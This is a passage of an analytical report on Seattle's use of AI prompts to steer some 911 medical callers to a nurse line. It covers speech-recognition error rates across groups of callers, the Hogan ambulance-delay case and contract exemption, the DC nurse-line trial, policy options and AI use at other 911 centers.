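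Dysarthria also matters on 911 calls because a stroke can cause it, so someone who has never had a speech disability may call with slurred speech. A dispatcher can recognize the slurring as a symptom, but a program that works only from a transcript may receive a few wrong words and no sign that the voice was abnormal.

Old age by itself seems to be less of a problem. In the tests by Tay and colleagues, English speakers over 50 had error rates of 0.2% to 2.9%, while children had rates of 18% to 29%. Van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues (2025) found in *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* that general-purpose recognizers transcribed most recordings of older Dutch adults well and even outperformed models adapted to older voices. Whisper was less accurate, however, for older people with dementia, whose speech was often quieter and less steady, according to *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition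 for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026).

### Noise, distress and short answers

Many of these tests used people reading aloud, and none used emergency calls. A 911 call is a conversation over a phone line, often with background noise and a frightened caller.

The closest public test to a medical 911 call is in *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (2025). The researchers ran 12 speech recognizers on 480 recordings meant to reflect conversations between EMTs and bystanders before an ambulance arrives. Two Whisper models did best, ahead of three from Google. A recognizer's accuracy on the whole conversation did not reliably predict its accuracy on the symptoms, the words that matter most for triage.

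Other recordings give an idea of how far accuracy can fall outside the laboratory:

- **Police body cameras.** A version of Whisper made 157 errors in a 484-word conversation, a rate of 32%, in *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026). Software that cleaned up the sound first made the transcript worse.
- **Nurses visiting patients at home.** The best of four recognizers in *Decoding disparities*, a study of Black and white patients, had an average error rate of 59%. The rate was 86% for remarks of fewer than five words and 37% for those of more than 11, mainly because the software attributed short remarks to the wrong speaker.
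- **Phone lines.** Simulating a standard landline raised the seven systems' average error rate on clearly read English from 4.1% to 10.4%, according to Tay and colleagues. Casual conversation started at 19.9% and rose only to 20.5%, so the way people talk did more damage than the phone line.

The results for short remarks are the most worrying for dispatch, because much of a medical call consists of a dispatcher's questions and answers such as "no," "a little" or "since this morning." In English, the seven systems had error rates of 39% to 74% on remarks of fewer than six words. People who checked samples from the same collection made errors on only 4.7% of words, so the recordings were not hard to understand.

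Distress is harder to assess because none of these tests compares calm and frightened callers. Not every caller is audibly upset. In *Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander's emotional stress state*, researchers rated 211 of 655 callers, about a third, as emotionally stressed, even though the calls were about cardiac arrests. Callers with minor problems are presumably calmer on average.

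Noise can widen the gap between groups. When Ginjala and colleagues added moderate background noise, Qwen3's error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and hardly changed for Canadian ones. When they blanked out large parts of the recordings, the relative gaps between groups mostly shrank because the transcripts became much worse for every group.

### From a misheard word to a wrong prompt

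A recognition error can affect a caller only through a series of steps. The recognizer turns the sound into words, a second program estimates from the words whether the problem is minor, and the dispatcher sees a prompt if the estimate passes the threshold. Corti's earlier cardiac arrest software worked this way, though the nurse-line software may also use pace and tone.

If a caller says, "He can't breathe properly," and the recognizer writes, "He can breathe properly," the software could miss a danger sign and give the wrong prompt. The opposite mistake is also possible. If someone with a sprained finger says, "no chest pain," and the recognizer drops the "no," the software may treat the call as a possible heart attack.

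Most speech recognition errors won't cause a wrong prompt, because callers repeat themselves, dispatchers ask again, and a misheard "the" makes no difference. A group with twice the word error rate could therefore have anything from the same rate of wrong prompts to far more than twice the rate, depending on which words the software gets wrong.

A bad transcript could even make an ambulance more likely. If the software needs clear evidence of a minor problem before it shows a prompt, a garbled transcript will usually not provide it, and the dispatcher will handle the call as before. The callers whose speech is transcribed least accurately would then have more missed prompts, which are much less dangerous than wrong ones. *TRIDENT* (2025), a design for triaging emergency calls from people with Caribbean accents, argues that stress, a shift into dialect and background noise all make transcripts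 worse and often accompany real emergencies. The system would therefore move a call up the queue when the recognizer is unsure of the words, and flag it for a person to listen to.

Neither Corti nor the Fire Department has said what the Seattle software does when its confidence is low. No public test shows how often a recognition error in Corti's system leads to a wrong or missed prompt, for any group of callers.

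### How an average can hide a doubled rate

One overall error rate from Corti could hide differences between groups of callers. In an invented example, 9,000 calls come from one group and 1,000 from another, and a tenth of each group's calls are suitable for the nurse line. The software gives correct prompts on 80% of the suitable calls in both groups, but it gives wrong prompts on 2% of the first group's unsuitable calls and 4% of the second's.

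| | First group | Second group | All callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Unsuitable for the nurse line | 8,100 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Wrong prompts | 162 | 36 | 198 |
| Wrong prompts per 100 unsuitable calls | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Correct prompts | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Share of prompts that are wrong | 18% | 31% | 20% |

The overall rate of 2.2% is misleading because it is close to the first group's rate. The raw counts are even more misleading, because the first group has more than four times as many wrong prompts as the second. An update could also lower the overall rate while widening the gap between the groups. If it cut the first group's rate to 1.5% and left the second group's at 4%, the overall rate would fall to 1.75%.

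To detect the difference, reviewers would have to check much more than a tenth of the second, smaller group's calls. In a random tenth of all calls, they would expect about 16 wrong prompts in the first group and four in the second. Equal rates would produce about two in the second group, and a difference that small could easily be chance. If they checked all 900 of the second group's unsuitable calls, they would find 36 wrong prompts where equal rates would produce about 20, which is very unlikely to be chance.

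### How dispatchers do with callers who speak limited English

Human dispatchers also make mistakes with these callers, and some of the best evidence comes from the county around Seattle. *The Effect of Language Barriers on Dispatching EMS Response* (Meischke, Calhoun and colleagues, 2013) compared 272 medical calls on which the dispatcher had noted a language barrier with 272 other calls, matched by dispatcher and type of complaint. The calls came from two centers that handled nearly all of King County's 911 calls outside the city.

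A language barrier added a median of 18 seconds before the dispatcher assigned a basic crew and 40 seconds before the dispatcher assigned paramedics. With a telephone interpreter, the delays were 52 and 118 seconds. Crews at the scene were also more likely to change the level of help on calls with a language barrier (odds ratio 2.36). Most clearly, dispatchers more often sent paramedics who turned out not to be needed. They also seemed to send too little help more often, but that difference could be chance.

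Dispatchers' mistakes may have been more harmful in an earlier study of presumed cardiac arrests. *Emergency communications with limited-english-proficiency populations* (Meischke, Chavez and colleagues, 2010) reported that dispatchers sent basic and advanced crews at the same time on 20% of calls with a language barrier and 38% of other calls. Most of the 123 dispatchers who answered a survey said that communication difficulties affected the care of callers with a language barrier.

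It is less clear how much patients suffered as a result. Tate (2015), in *The Need for More Prehospital Research on Language Barriers*, found only one dispatch study that tracked patient outcomes. In that study, fewer patients survived a cardiac arrest when the call involved a language barrier, but the difference could be due to chance. Interpreters do not fully solve the problem. In a King County experiment that Tate describes, people with limited English understood CPR instructions better through an interpreter, but they started nearly two minutes later and their CPR was no better.

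Dispatchers without AI already served callers with a language barrier worse in some ways, so even imperfect software could improve on that. But King County's protocol included a safeguard. Dispatchers were told to send a basic crew to every medical call as soon as they had the address, so help was often on the way before anyone had sorted out the language problem. Transferring a caller to a nurse line holds back that crew. The 2013 study also can't show how well dispatchers choose which callers to send to a nurse, because the researchers excluded the eight language-barrier calls that had gone to a nurse line.

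### The linguists' objection and the argument from consistency

Emily Bender, a computational linguist who lives in Seattle, had used automatic transcription of emergency calls as her "nightmare example" for years before she learned that her own city was using AI on them. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *In Seattle, 911 Uses “AI” to Process Your Calls*, argue that speech technology does not work equally well for everyone. They write that the city can't know the system works as it should without testing it on every accent, age group and disability among its possible callers. They add that such systems work best when people are relatively calm. They grant that Seattle avoids one common danger, misheard street names, because it uses the AI to suggest a nurse and not to take down the address.

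The recent tests support the pair's demand for testing by group, but give less support to their claim that the software is sure to harm anyone whose speech is outside the mainstream. Some recognizers handle mild dysarthria and many second-language accents nearly as well as standard speech, and with a cautious design, poor recognition could lead to extra ambulances being sent. The objection is a strong reason not to rely on an untested system, but it does not establish that Corti's system is unfair.

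The best argument for the software is that people are inconsistent and may take a caller less seriously because of an accent or broken English. Software applies the same rule to every call, and in Copenhagen Corti's program outperformed dispatchers for both men and women. If Seattle dispatchers underestimate some callers, and the software never prompted them on those callers' serious cases, it would at least not make the problem worse.

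Applying one rule to every caller treats them equally only if the software recognizes each caller's words about equally well. So far, the prompts have not made Seattle's dispatchers more consistent.

Automation could help callers with limited English in a less risky way. In the 2013 study, dispatchers waited an average of 49 seconds between reaching the interpreting service and reaching an interpreter, much of it spent exchanging identification numbers. Meischke and colleagues suggested automating that step. A mistake there might delay a caller by some seconds, but it would not hold back an ambulance.

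## What can happen to callers sent to a nurse line

In April 2022, two months after Seattle's nurse line opened, 71-year-old Pamela Hogan waited more than ten hours for an ambulance that one of its nurses had ordered. The crew left without her, and she apparently died without receiving any care. AI had no part in transferring her call to the nurse line, but the case shows what can go wrong after a dispatcher hands over a call.

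### Hogan's calls

Hogan, a retired executive assistant with rheumatoid arthritis, called 911 at 4:18 p.m. on April 8 because her knees hurt so much that she couldn't get out of bed. The dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line. She told the nurse that she had been stuck in bed all day and that her pain was 10 out of 10. The nurse ordered an ambulance and recommended care within four hours, and an AMR dispatcher in Seattle estimated that the ambulance would take three to four hours to arrive. Hogan was no longer on the phone, so she heard neither figure, according to Beekman, who reconstructed the evening from call recordings and court documents.

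| Time | What happened next |
|---|---|
| 4:26 p.m. | Hogan calls 911 to say that she can't walk to the door to unlock it |
| 4:55 p.m. | She calls again and learns how long the wait will be. A dispatcher suggests a cab, but she can't get into a car |
| 5:25 p.m. | She says she has congestive heart failure and asks whether that moves her up. The dispatcher replies, "We're not going to play that game" |
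| 8:28 p.m. | The nurse's four hours are up. An AMR dispatcher tells her to expect another 60 to 90 minutes |
| 2:29 a.m. | AMR leaves a voicemail saying that an ambulance is on its way |

By the time of the voicemail, AMR ambulances had reached about three dozen other Seattle patients who called 911 after Hogan did but did not go through the nurse line. According to AMR's log, the company canceled her ride as "patient not found" three minutes after the crew arrived at her building. She lived on the seventh floor, visitors needed someone to buzz them in, and the building's office closed at night. She had told the Fire Department and AMR that crews could break down her door. Nobody found her body for six weeks.

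### The lawsuit and the settlement

Hogan's estate sued the city and AMR in 2025 for wrongful death, accusing both of gross negligence. The city and AMR denied the claims and argued that nobody could show the delay had killed her.

It is unclear when Hogan died. The medical examiner's office dated her death to April 9 and gave the cause as probable heart disease, but nobody performed an autopsy. Someone used her phone on April 10 to call a medical clinic and her bank. If that was Hogan, she was alive at least a day after the ambulance left. But the receipts and food in her apartment all dated from before her 911 calls. Medical experts for the estate said that lying immobile for so long had probably worsened her heart condition. Experts for the other side said the Fire Department and the nurse line had responded appropriately to a complaint of knee pain.

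King County Superior Court Judge David Keenan declined to dismiss the case, according to Beekman's *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman’s 10-hour ambulance wait*. He ruled that the city owed Hogan a duty of care, and he did not rule out its responsibility for what its contractor did. A jury was due to hear the case in September 2026.

The case never went to trial. In the summer, the estate agreed to drop the city as a defendant and settled with AMR a few hours later, on confidential terms. AMR also paid for the city's defense. Washington State requires cities to disclose their settlements, but Seattle was no longer a party to this one. Peter Mullenix, a malpractice attorney who advises a patient-safety group, told Beekman that the timing may have been "legal gamesmanship" to keep the terms secret. No court decided whether the city or AMR was liable. The settlement is not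 evidence that the wait caused her death, since companies also settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

### Why the case is not an AI failure

Hogan called 20 months before dispatchers began receiving live AI prompts. According to the department, Corti's software checked only finished calls in 2022, so a dispatcher transferred her without any suggestion from the AI.

Some accounts still link Hogan's death to the AI. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects reports of harm from AI. Its entry on Seattle, *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls*, describes the AI as "contributing to delayed emergency responses and at least one wrongful death lawsuit." The claim about the lawsuit is wrong, and Beekman had reported no case of a wrong prompt delaying an ambulance. An AI wrote the entry, and a notice on the page warns against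 treating it as the OECD's official view. The error probably comes from Beekman's June article, which covered Hogan's death and the prompts a few lines apart.

The case is still relevant to the prompts because a caller transferred after a wrong prompt today would enter much the same system. The nurse is supposed to catch dispatchers' mistakes, and Hogan's nurse did recognize that she needed a hospital, but that was not enough to get her there. When Hogan called back, nobody reassessed her, even after she mentioned heart failure. Once a dispatcher had sent her to the nurse line, the others treated her calls as complaints about the wait.

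A caller who can walk can take a cab when an ambulance is late, or accept a ride-share trip offered by a nurse, but Hogan's disability ruled out both. The same wait can therefore be more dangerous for people with disabilities, even if the software and the dispatchers transfer them to the nurse line no more often than anyone else.

### The exemption from time standards

Before 2022, AMR's ambulances had to arrive within 11½ minutes on more urgent calls and within an hour on less urgent ones, at least 90% of the time. In 2021 they were late on about 20% of calls, and AMR paid the city nearly $1.4 million in penalties, according to KUOW's *Seattle ambulance contractor paid nearly $1.4 million in fines last year*. AMR blamed staff shortages and crowded emergency rooms, where crews could wait up to four hours to hand over a patient.

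In 2022 the Fire Department amended the contract so that the standards no longer applied to ambulances ordered by nurses. Hogan's ten-hour wait was therefore within the contract. AMR also leaves nurse-ordered trips out of its monthly reports to the department. More than 4,600 rides were exempt in 2025, and a new five-year contract signed that September kept the exemption.

City and AMR officials defend the change on the ground that ambulances should go first to the patients in most danger. They have a point, because a strict one-hour limit could force AMR to send its last free ambulance to someone with a sore knee while a sicker patient waits. But the old contract already gave less urgent patients a longer limit, and the amendment removed that limit altogether.

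AMR now says it no longer incurs late penalties in Seattle, and credits the nurse line and better recruiting. Removing exempt rides from the count cannot fully explain the change. AMR makes about 50,000 responses a year. If 20% were still late, including all 4,600 exempt rides, about 12% of the remaining responses would be late, which is more than the contract allows. But the exemption can also help crews reach other patients on time, because they can leave exempt rides until last.

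Some of the officials responsible for the program did not know about the exemption. Lisa Herbold, who chaired the council's public safety committee in 2022 and supported the nurse line, told Beekman that she would have objected if she had known the city would stop tracking the waits. Tim Burgess, a deputy mayor from 2022 to 2025, said he hadn't known either and called it a mistake. The council never formally reviewed the amendment, because contracts of this type don't normally need its approval. In the Seattle Fire Department's launch announcement, an executive of AMR's parent company promised callers "expedited pathways to treatment," but the announcement did not mention the exemption.

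### Why nobody knows how common long waits are

The city cannot say whether Hogan's wait was extremely rare. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins told the council committee in September 2026 that such a call "is up to AMR to track," Beekman reported. KIRO 7 described his answer as acknowledging a gap in oversight.

One known case among thousands of rides is too little to estimate how often nurse-ordered ambulances arrive later than the nurse recommended. If it happened on 1% of the 4,600 rides in 2025, it would have affected 46 patients, and at 10% it would have affected 460. Hogan called when AMR was performing badly, with nearly $500,000 in new penalties by May 1, 2022, so typical waits may be much shorter now.

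AMR probably has the data to calculate the wait for every nurse-ordered ride, since the log it disclosed in the lawsuit was detailed enough to show a cancellation three minutes after a crew arrived. Councilmember Bob Kettle wants the city to start tracking these waits.

A spokesperson for then-Mayor Bruce Harrell told Beekman that the program consistently got positive reviews in surveys. Surveys are a poor way to find the worst failures because someone in Hogan's position cannot respond to them.

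### Cities that kept the standards

Other cities with nurse lines have made different choices, as Beekman, in *Seattle patient’s 10-hour wait for ambulance raises concerns about 911 triage systems*, found:

| City | Who runs the nurse line | Time standards for nurse-ordered ambulances |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle | AMR's parent company | None |
| Spokane, Washington | AMR | Exempt from strict limits |
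| Vancouver, Washington | AMR | Same as for other ambulances, with penalties for delays |
| Washington, DC | AMR's parent company | Same as for other ambulances, because nurses send the caller back to 911 |
| Fort Worth, Texas | The 911 agency, when it set up the line | Kept |

Vancouver is the most useful comparison for Seattle because it kept its standards while using the same contractor. "They're still a person waiting for service," Michelle Bresee, an analyst for the city, told Beekman. Fort Worth built its own nurse line, which the Seattle Fire Department said it couldn't afford to do.

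Fort Worth's system also upgraded the response automatically if a patient kept calling back or an ambulance took longer than expected, sometimes by returning the patient to a nurse or sending a paramedic to check. Hogan's case would have met both conditions by early evening. Seattle has no such automatic triggers, according to the Fire Department.

Santa Clara County in California accepted an exemption like Seattle's. Ken Miller, then medical director of its 911 system, said he was "never satisfied I had enough transparency." Beekman compared the cities' rules but not their waiting times, so it is unclear how much the standards shorten waits.

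### The randomized trial in Washington, DC

The best evidence for nurse lines comes from Washington, DC, where AMR's parent company launched its program in 2018. By about 2015, the city was at times running out of ambulances. Roughly one in four of its medical calls did not need an emergency response, according to *Can nurses at the 911 call center improve care?* by The Lab @ DC, a research group in the city government. The Lab tested the nurse line in a randomized trial from April 2018 to early 2019.

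Kevin Wilson, one of the researchers, explained the design on the podcast *Probable Causation* (Episode 83, 2022). Call takers asked their usual questions until they reached a code for the caller's problem. Of the thousands of codes, 50 minor ones qualified for the nurse line. The patient also had to be an adult calling for themselves, and a nurse had to be free. The software then randomly split the eligible callers in half. For one half, the call taker's screen offered a nurse as well as the usual ambulance options. For the other half, the nurse button was grayed out.

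Veeva's *911 nurse triage line*, a summary of the trial's registration, lists 6,053 participants. The results for ambulances, as given in Georgetown University’s McCourt School of Public Policy's *How nurse-led triage is better connecting DC’s 911 callers to appropriate care*, cover all callers. The other results cover only callers on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, who made up about half of the total:

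| Outcome | Usual response | Nurse available |
|---|---|---|
| 911 sent an ambulance | 97% | 56% |
| An ambulance took the patient to a hospital | 73% | 45% |
| Emergency room visit within 24 hours (Medicaid) | 29.5% | 25.1% |
| Primary care visit within 24 hours (Medicaid) | 2.5% | 8.2% |

These effects are large, and other changes in the city cannot explain them because chance decided who could speak to a nurse. But they did not last. Six months later, about 43% of the Medicaid patients in each group had visited an emergency room, and the same share had seen a primary care doctor. Jennifer Doleac, the podcast's host, suggested that a single call was too little to change people's habits, and Wilson agreed.

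The savings are also uncertain. The researchers estimated that the program avoided about $1.5 million in ambulance rides for about $1 million in funding. But a city has to buy whole ambulances, so fewer rides may not reduce what it spends on running the service.

### What the trial can and cannot establish about safety

Wilson said the researchers detected "no obvious negative health outcomes." This is reassuring about common harms but not about rare ones. At the Dallas-area study's rate of about one critical illness per 1,600 patients, the roughly 3,000 callers in the nurse group would have included about two critically ill people. Even if the nurse line had doubled the danger to such patients, the researchers would almost certainly have missed it in a trial of this size. Seattle transfers more callers each year than the whole trial enrolled.

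The four outcomes that city officials chose in advance as measures of success all concerned the use of ambulances, emergency rooms and primary care, and none concerned safety. The researchers could follow only the Medicaid patients after the call, and they had trouble matching people across records because call takers often misspelled names.

The trial offers some support for relying on human judgment. Call takers who could have chosen the nurse sent help directly instead about 40% of the time, though a button has less influence on them than a message recommending a transfer would. Callers could also insist on an ambulance at any point.

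### How Seattle's nurse line differs

In Washington, DC, the nurses were in the 911 center. The city still requires the company to place a nurse there, link its computers to the city's and check patients' medical histories. Beekman found none of these requirements in Seattle's contract. A history check might have revealed Hogan's heart condition, which her nurse did not ask about.

The two cities also select callers differently. The DC trial used a fixed list of complaints, applied after a full set of questions, and excluded anyone calling for another person. Corti's AI also analyzes calls made for a relative or a stranger. The DC list included indigestion, which a patient can confuse with a heart attack, but a doctor can read the list and remove such an item. Scoggins has described only in general terms what triggers a nurse-line prompt in Seattle.

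Seattle's nurses also seem to divert fewer callers from ambulances than the trial's nurses did. If call takers in the trial kept 40% of the nurse group and nearly all of those callers got an ambulance, nurses must have ordered one for somewhat more than a quarter of the people they spoke to. Seattle's nurses ordered one for 59% in 2024. The groups of callers may not be comparable, and Seattle's nurses may be more cautious. Sayre, the medical director, told Beekman that the difficulty was finding other places that could see the patients.

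Before the launch in DC, local activists objected that nobody had told them about the changes to 911. The Lab @ DC invited them to its office, described the program and discussed their concerns. The researchers later wrote that the meeting had reminded them to publish their evaluation plans in advance and involve the public early.

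## Proposals for Seattle, and what other 911 centers do

Researchers in Washington, DC, consulted residents before their nurse line began. Seattle can no longer do that because its live prompts are already in use. It can still either switch the prompts off until a public evaluation is complete or keep them on during an evaluation. With either choice, it can also change the ambulance contract first, tell callers about the AI, or do both.

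### Suspending the prompts

In November 2026, when the 2019 warning became public, experts called for use of the AI to be suspended, according to FireRescue1, whose summary does not name them. Their best argument is that callers bear the risk while the error rate is unknown. The technology officer recommended precautions when the AI was still an experiment, and a suspension would at least put them in place before the AI is used again.

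Some earlier critics did not go that far. In June, Jevan Hutson, the privacy attorney, told Beekman that he was not "categorically against" AI on 911 calls, but that "the governance is not matching the stakes." Franziska Roesner, the computer scientist, thought it was unclear whether the AI was good or bad for callers. Tech Policy Lab's *TPL leaders weigh in on Seattle’s AI use in 911 calls* (2026) notes that both are faculty associates of the University of Washington lab that Ryan Calo co-directs. The three are therefore less independent of one another than they appear when quoted separately, and they work at the university that is evaluating the program.

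Suspending the prompts would hurt some callers if the prompts help. Suppose the prompts caused the whole 32% rise in transfers that the department reported, and suspending them reversed it. Dispatchers would make about 1,900 fewer transfers a year and would send help to those callers immediately. By the department's earlier figures, about 28% of transfers ended without an ambulance, so AMR would make roughly 540 more trips a year on top of its 50,000 responses. Occasionally, one of those trips would delay an ambulance for someone sicker. But if 1% of the extra transfers were mistakes, about 19 people a year would get an ambulance sooner.

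Both numbers would be smaller if the prompts had less influence. The yearly totals suggest that most of the growth in transfers came before December 2023, in which case a suspension would do little harm and protect few people. Busier ambulances would affect people across the city, while wrong prompts might mostly affect callers with a particular accent.

The department could also keep the software running but hide its prompts from dispatchers. Evaluators could then count its errors for each group of callers without the prompts affecting anyone's care. This would not satisfy people who object to Corti's software listening to the calls.

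Mayor Katie Wilson has paused an AI tool before. In March 2026 she halted the citywide rollout of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to city employees (Sanford, *Seattle mayor pumps the brakes on the city's AI chatbot adoption*, 2026). About six weeks later she let employees use it, crediting city staff with months of work on security, privacy and training (City of Seattle, *Seattle's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Vision*, 2026). Holding back a new tool that summarizes meetings is easier than withdrawing one that dispatchers have used for three years, but the city was more careful with Copilot than it had been with the 911 software, which can affect who gets an ambulance.

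### Keeping the prompts on during the evaluation

In practice, the department is doing this while the university evaluates the program. The best reason for it is that a test with hidden prompts can't measure how dispatchers react to visible ones, and the trials in Copenhagen and Sweden found very different reactions. Callers would also keep any benefit in the meantime. Bill Schrier, who once led Seattle's technology department, told Beekman that AI triage will spread in emergency services "because it's going to improve the service."

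The drawback is that callers remain part of a test without being told. The department has not published an end date for the evaluation or an error rate at which it would switch the prompts off.

The city has rules for AI pilots that would make the evaluation stricter. The *Artificial Intelligence Usage Report* (2026) from Seattle IT, the city's technology department, says departments must compare a pilot with their previous way of working and measure its accuracy, including through bias audits. These checks would come close to addressing the officer's concerns. However, the rules set no figure for acceptable accuracy, which matters most, though they do set a target of 80% for the share of users who find a tool valuable. The rules are also for pilots, whereas Seattle IT lists Corti as approved software already in use.

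### Changing the ambulance contract first

Councilmember Bob Kettle, who chairs the public safety committee, has pushed this option hardest. In June he declined to comment on the AI because he needed to "do some due diligence." He called fire officials before his committee on September 8 and afterward told Beekman that better oversight of ambulances ordered through the nurse line was "the main to-do item." He wants the city to track how long those patients wait and to consider applying time standards to them.

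Councilmember Rob Saka supports using such AI tools as long as people remain in the loop "end to end," KIRO 7 reported. The department believes it already meets that condition, since a dispatcher decides whether to transfer the call and a nurse then takes over.

The argument for starting with the contract is that shorter waits protect callers whatever caused the mistake. A time limit might have helped Pamela Hogan, whose transfer involved no AI, and it could help someone transferred after a wrong prompt, if the nurse realizes the caller needs an ambulance. It would not help a caller whom the nurse wrongly advises to stay home. It would also leave the prompts unchanged, so any lower accuracy for some groups would continue.

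AMR would have to agree to any change in the five-year contract it signed in 2025. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins said that changing it early could be complicated. "We haven't asked that question," he told Beekman. "We can ask that question." AMR could want something in return, and strict limits on waits might pull ambulances away from sicker patients. Tracking the waits without penalties should be easier to negotiate. The department already meets AMR every quarter about the nurse line and could ask for the waiting times at those meetings.

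### Telling callers

Calo argues that a disclosure notice gives 911 callers no real choice, but that anyone wrongly diverted still has a right to know how it happened.

Many notices about data and AI are written as if people can go elsewhere. A customer who dislikes a bank's chatbot can visit a branch or change banks, but a person whose husband has collapsed can only call 911. Calo's argument therefore depends on holding the city accountable afterward, and it remains valid even if callers in an emergency cannot meaningfully consent.

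A general notice would do only part of what Calo wants. Cheryl Kauffman, who runs a patient advocacy business in Seattle, said "I can't imagine" ordinary residents guessing that AI is involved in their 911 calls. A page on the department's website would help with that. But someone who waited hours for an ambulance would need to know whether a prompt appeared during their own call and how the dispatcher responded. The department would have to record every prompt and give callers access to the records. Many people would never think to ask, so the department could instead send everyone it transfers, about 22 people a day, a short message to say whether the software had suggested the transfer.

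Soham Gadgil, a doctoral student at the University of Washington who studies transparency in medical AI, wants more than that. He told Beekman that callers and the department need to know how the AI uses callers' information and how well it performs. The department can't tell callers how well the AI performs until it has measured that.

Disclosure has drawbacks too, though they are probably modest. Some people might hesitate to call 911, or exaggerate their symptoms to avoid the nurse line. Learning about a prompt could also mislead a caller into thinking it caused the transfer, when the dispatcher might have made the transfer anyway.

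ComplianceHub (2026), a website on regulatory compliance, goes further and argues that because individual callers can't consent, the community has to decide whether to use the prompts before the system goes live. On that view, telling callers now would not make up for the lack of a community debate beforehand.

### What the city has disclosed and promised

The city described the prompts in a public document before The Seattle Times published its June article. The document, a Seattle IT usage report that the council had requested, is dated April 1, when the newspaper was already asking questions. An appendix lists Corti among dozens of AI products. According to the entry, the software listens to the first 30 seconds of 911 calls and flags less serious ones for the nurse line, as "a visual cue only."

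A resident who found the entry would have had trouble understanding the full report. In the main text, Seattle IT describes Corti as a Police Department pilot for non-emergency calls. The appendix dates the system to 2019 but does not distinguish the early checks of finished calls from the live prompts.

The 30-second limit, if accurate, matters for equity because a caller who speaks slowly due to a disability, or who searches for words in a second language, gives the software less information in that time. If a caller first mentions chest pain after 40 seconds, the dispatcher will still hear it, but it will be too late for the software to use. The department could reduce this risk by delaying the prompt until the dispatcher has asked about the main danger signs.

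The public register that Wilson promised in her May vision could improve on the April entry. It would explain the basics of how the city's AI tools work and which policies govern them. An accurate entry for Corti would give residents general notice, but not error rates or a record of their own calls. The city also has a new AI officer to coordinate its use of AI and answer to the public for it.

Her planned audits are less likely to cover the prompts. She expects to develop the audits over several years, modeled on work in the European Union. They are also meant for generative AI, and a program that sorts calls probably isn't generative. Her spokesperson separately promised in June to assess uses of AI that the city had already authorized, a description that fits the prompts much better.

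The department has partly kept Assistant Chief Chris Lombard's promise to be open from then on. It published an assessment of its new note-taking app, but it has said little about the prompts beyond Scoggins's short description at the hearing and that an evaluation exists. By early December there was no public sign that the city had suspended the prompts or renegotiated AMR's contract. Seattle IT's next report to the council on AI is due on December 31.

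### How common AI is in 911 centers

Seattle was early to use AI on live calls. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, published on December 4, reported that 42% of 911 centers are now using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 people who work in emergency communications.

The survey is a rough guide at best. Several respondents could work at the same large center, so 42% of respondents may not mean 42% of centers. People interested in AI may also have been more willing to answer. "Evaluating" could mean little more than looking at a product, so the share of centers that use AI on live calls must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

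The respondents' preferences are more useful for judging Seattle. They thought AI should start with routine tasks such as transcribing calls, handling non-emergency calls and translating. They also broadly agreed that it would never replace human public safety workers, although they have an interest in that being true. Seattle uses AI to suggest which 911 callers should not get an ambulance straight away, which is very different from the routine tasks they named. Their views suggest that the department started with a harder use than many people in the field would choose, but they are not evidence that its prompts are unsafe.

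### What other centers use it for

| Place | What the AI does | A serious mistake it could make |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle | Suggests sending some 911 medical callers to a nurse | Suggesting a nurse for someone who needs an ambulance |
| Snohomish County, Washington | Answers the non-emergency line | Treating an emergency as routine |
| Snohomish County, Washington | Checks that dispatchers have gathered the necessary details on 911 calls | Marking a question as answered when it was not |
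| Kitsap County, Washington | Answers the non-emergency line | Treating an emergency as routine |
| Boston | Checks the quality of finished medical calls | Giving managers a wrong picture of a dispatcher's work |
| New Orleans | Asks some 911 callers whether they are reporting a known car crash | Mistaking a new emergency for the known crash |

Boston's use carries the least risk to callers because the AI analyzes calls only after they end. Seattle's Fire Department used AI the same way until December 2023.

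AI has a more visible role in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, where a voice agent named Ava has handled more than 200,000 non-emergency calls since late 2024, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. During the first 48 hours of a severe storm, the line received about 2,500 calls, and Ava passed 149 of them, about 6%, to human dispatchers as possible emergencies. One was from a woman whose husband had a health condition and was stuck in a chair lift between floors. The transfers show that Ava can catch emergencies, but not how reliably, because FOX 13 Seattle doesn't report how many it missed.

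Ava depends on speech recognition even more than Seattle's prompts do, because it conducts the whole conversation. A caller with severely slurred speech could have trouble with it. But callers who talk to a machine at length know that it is a machine, and they can ask for a person, KIRO 7 reported. They can also hang up and dial 911, whereas a Seattle caller has already dialed 911 and doesn't know that the software is there.

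Before Ava, people calling Snohomish's non-emergency line could wait 10 to 15 minutes for an answer, so even an imperfect machine may serve them better than the old system did. In Seattle, a trained dispatcher is already on the line when the prompt appears, so the software is worth having only if it improves on that dispatcher's judgment.

Snohomish dispatchers use a second program from the same Seattle company, Aurelian, on 911 calls. The program, Cora, does not speak to callers. Kurt Mills, who directs the county's 911 center, described it as an assistant that provides "checkmarks and confirmation" that a dispatcher has collected all the information. Cora could still mishear an answer, but it is meant to make the dispatcher's questioning more complete, whereas a nurse-line prompt can cut it short.

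Kitsap County, across Puget Sound from Seattle, began using Ava on its non-emergency line in May 2026. Kevin De Liban, whose nonprofit TechTonic Justice advocates for low-income people, told Beekman that cities short of money could come to rely more on AI: "At some point, you're going to be talking with an AI voice agent." Mills says emergency callers want a human and will always get one in Snohomish.

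New Orleans uses a voice agent on its 911 line. According to ComplianceHub, the agent answers only when someone has already reported a crash, the new caller is within about 200 meters of it and no call taker is free. It identifies itself as New Orleans 911 and asks whether the person is calling about that crash. If the caller gives any answer other than yes, the call returns to the queue for a person. The city had not announced the agent before August 2026, when officials confirmed that it had been answering such calls since 2023.
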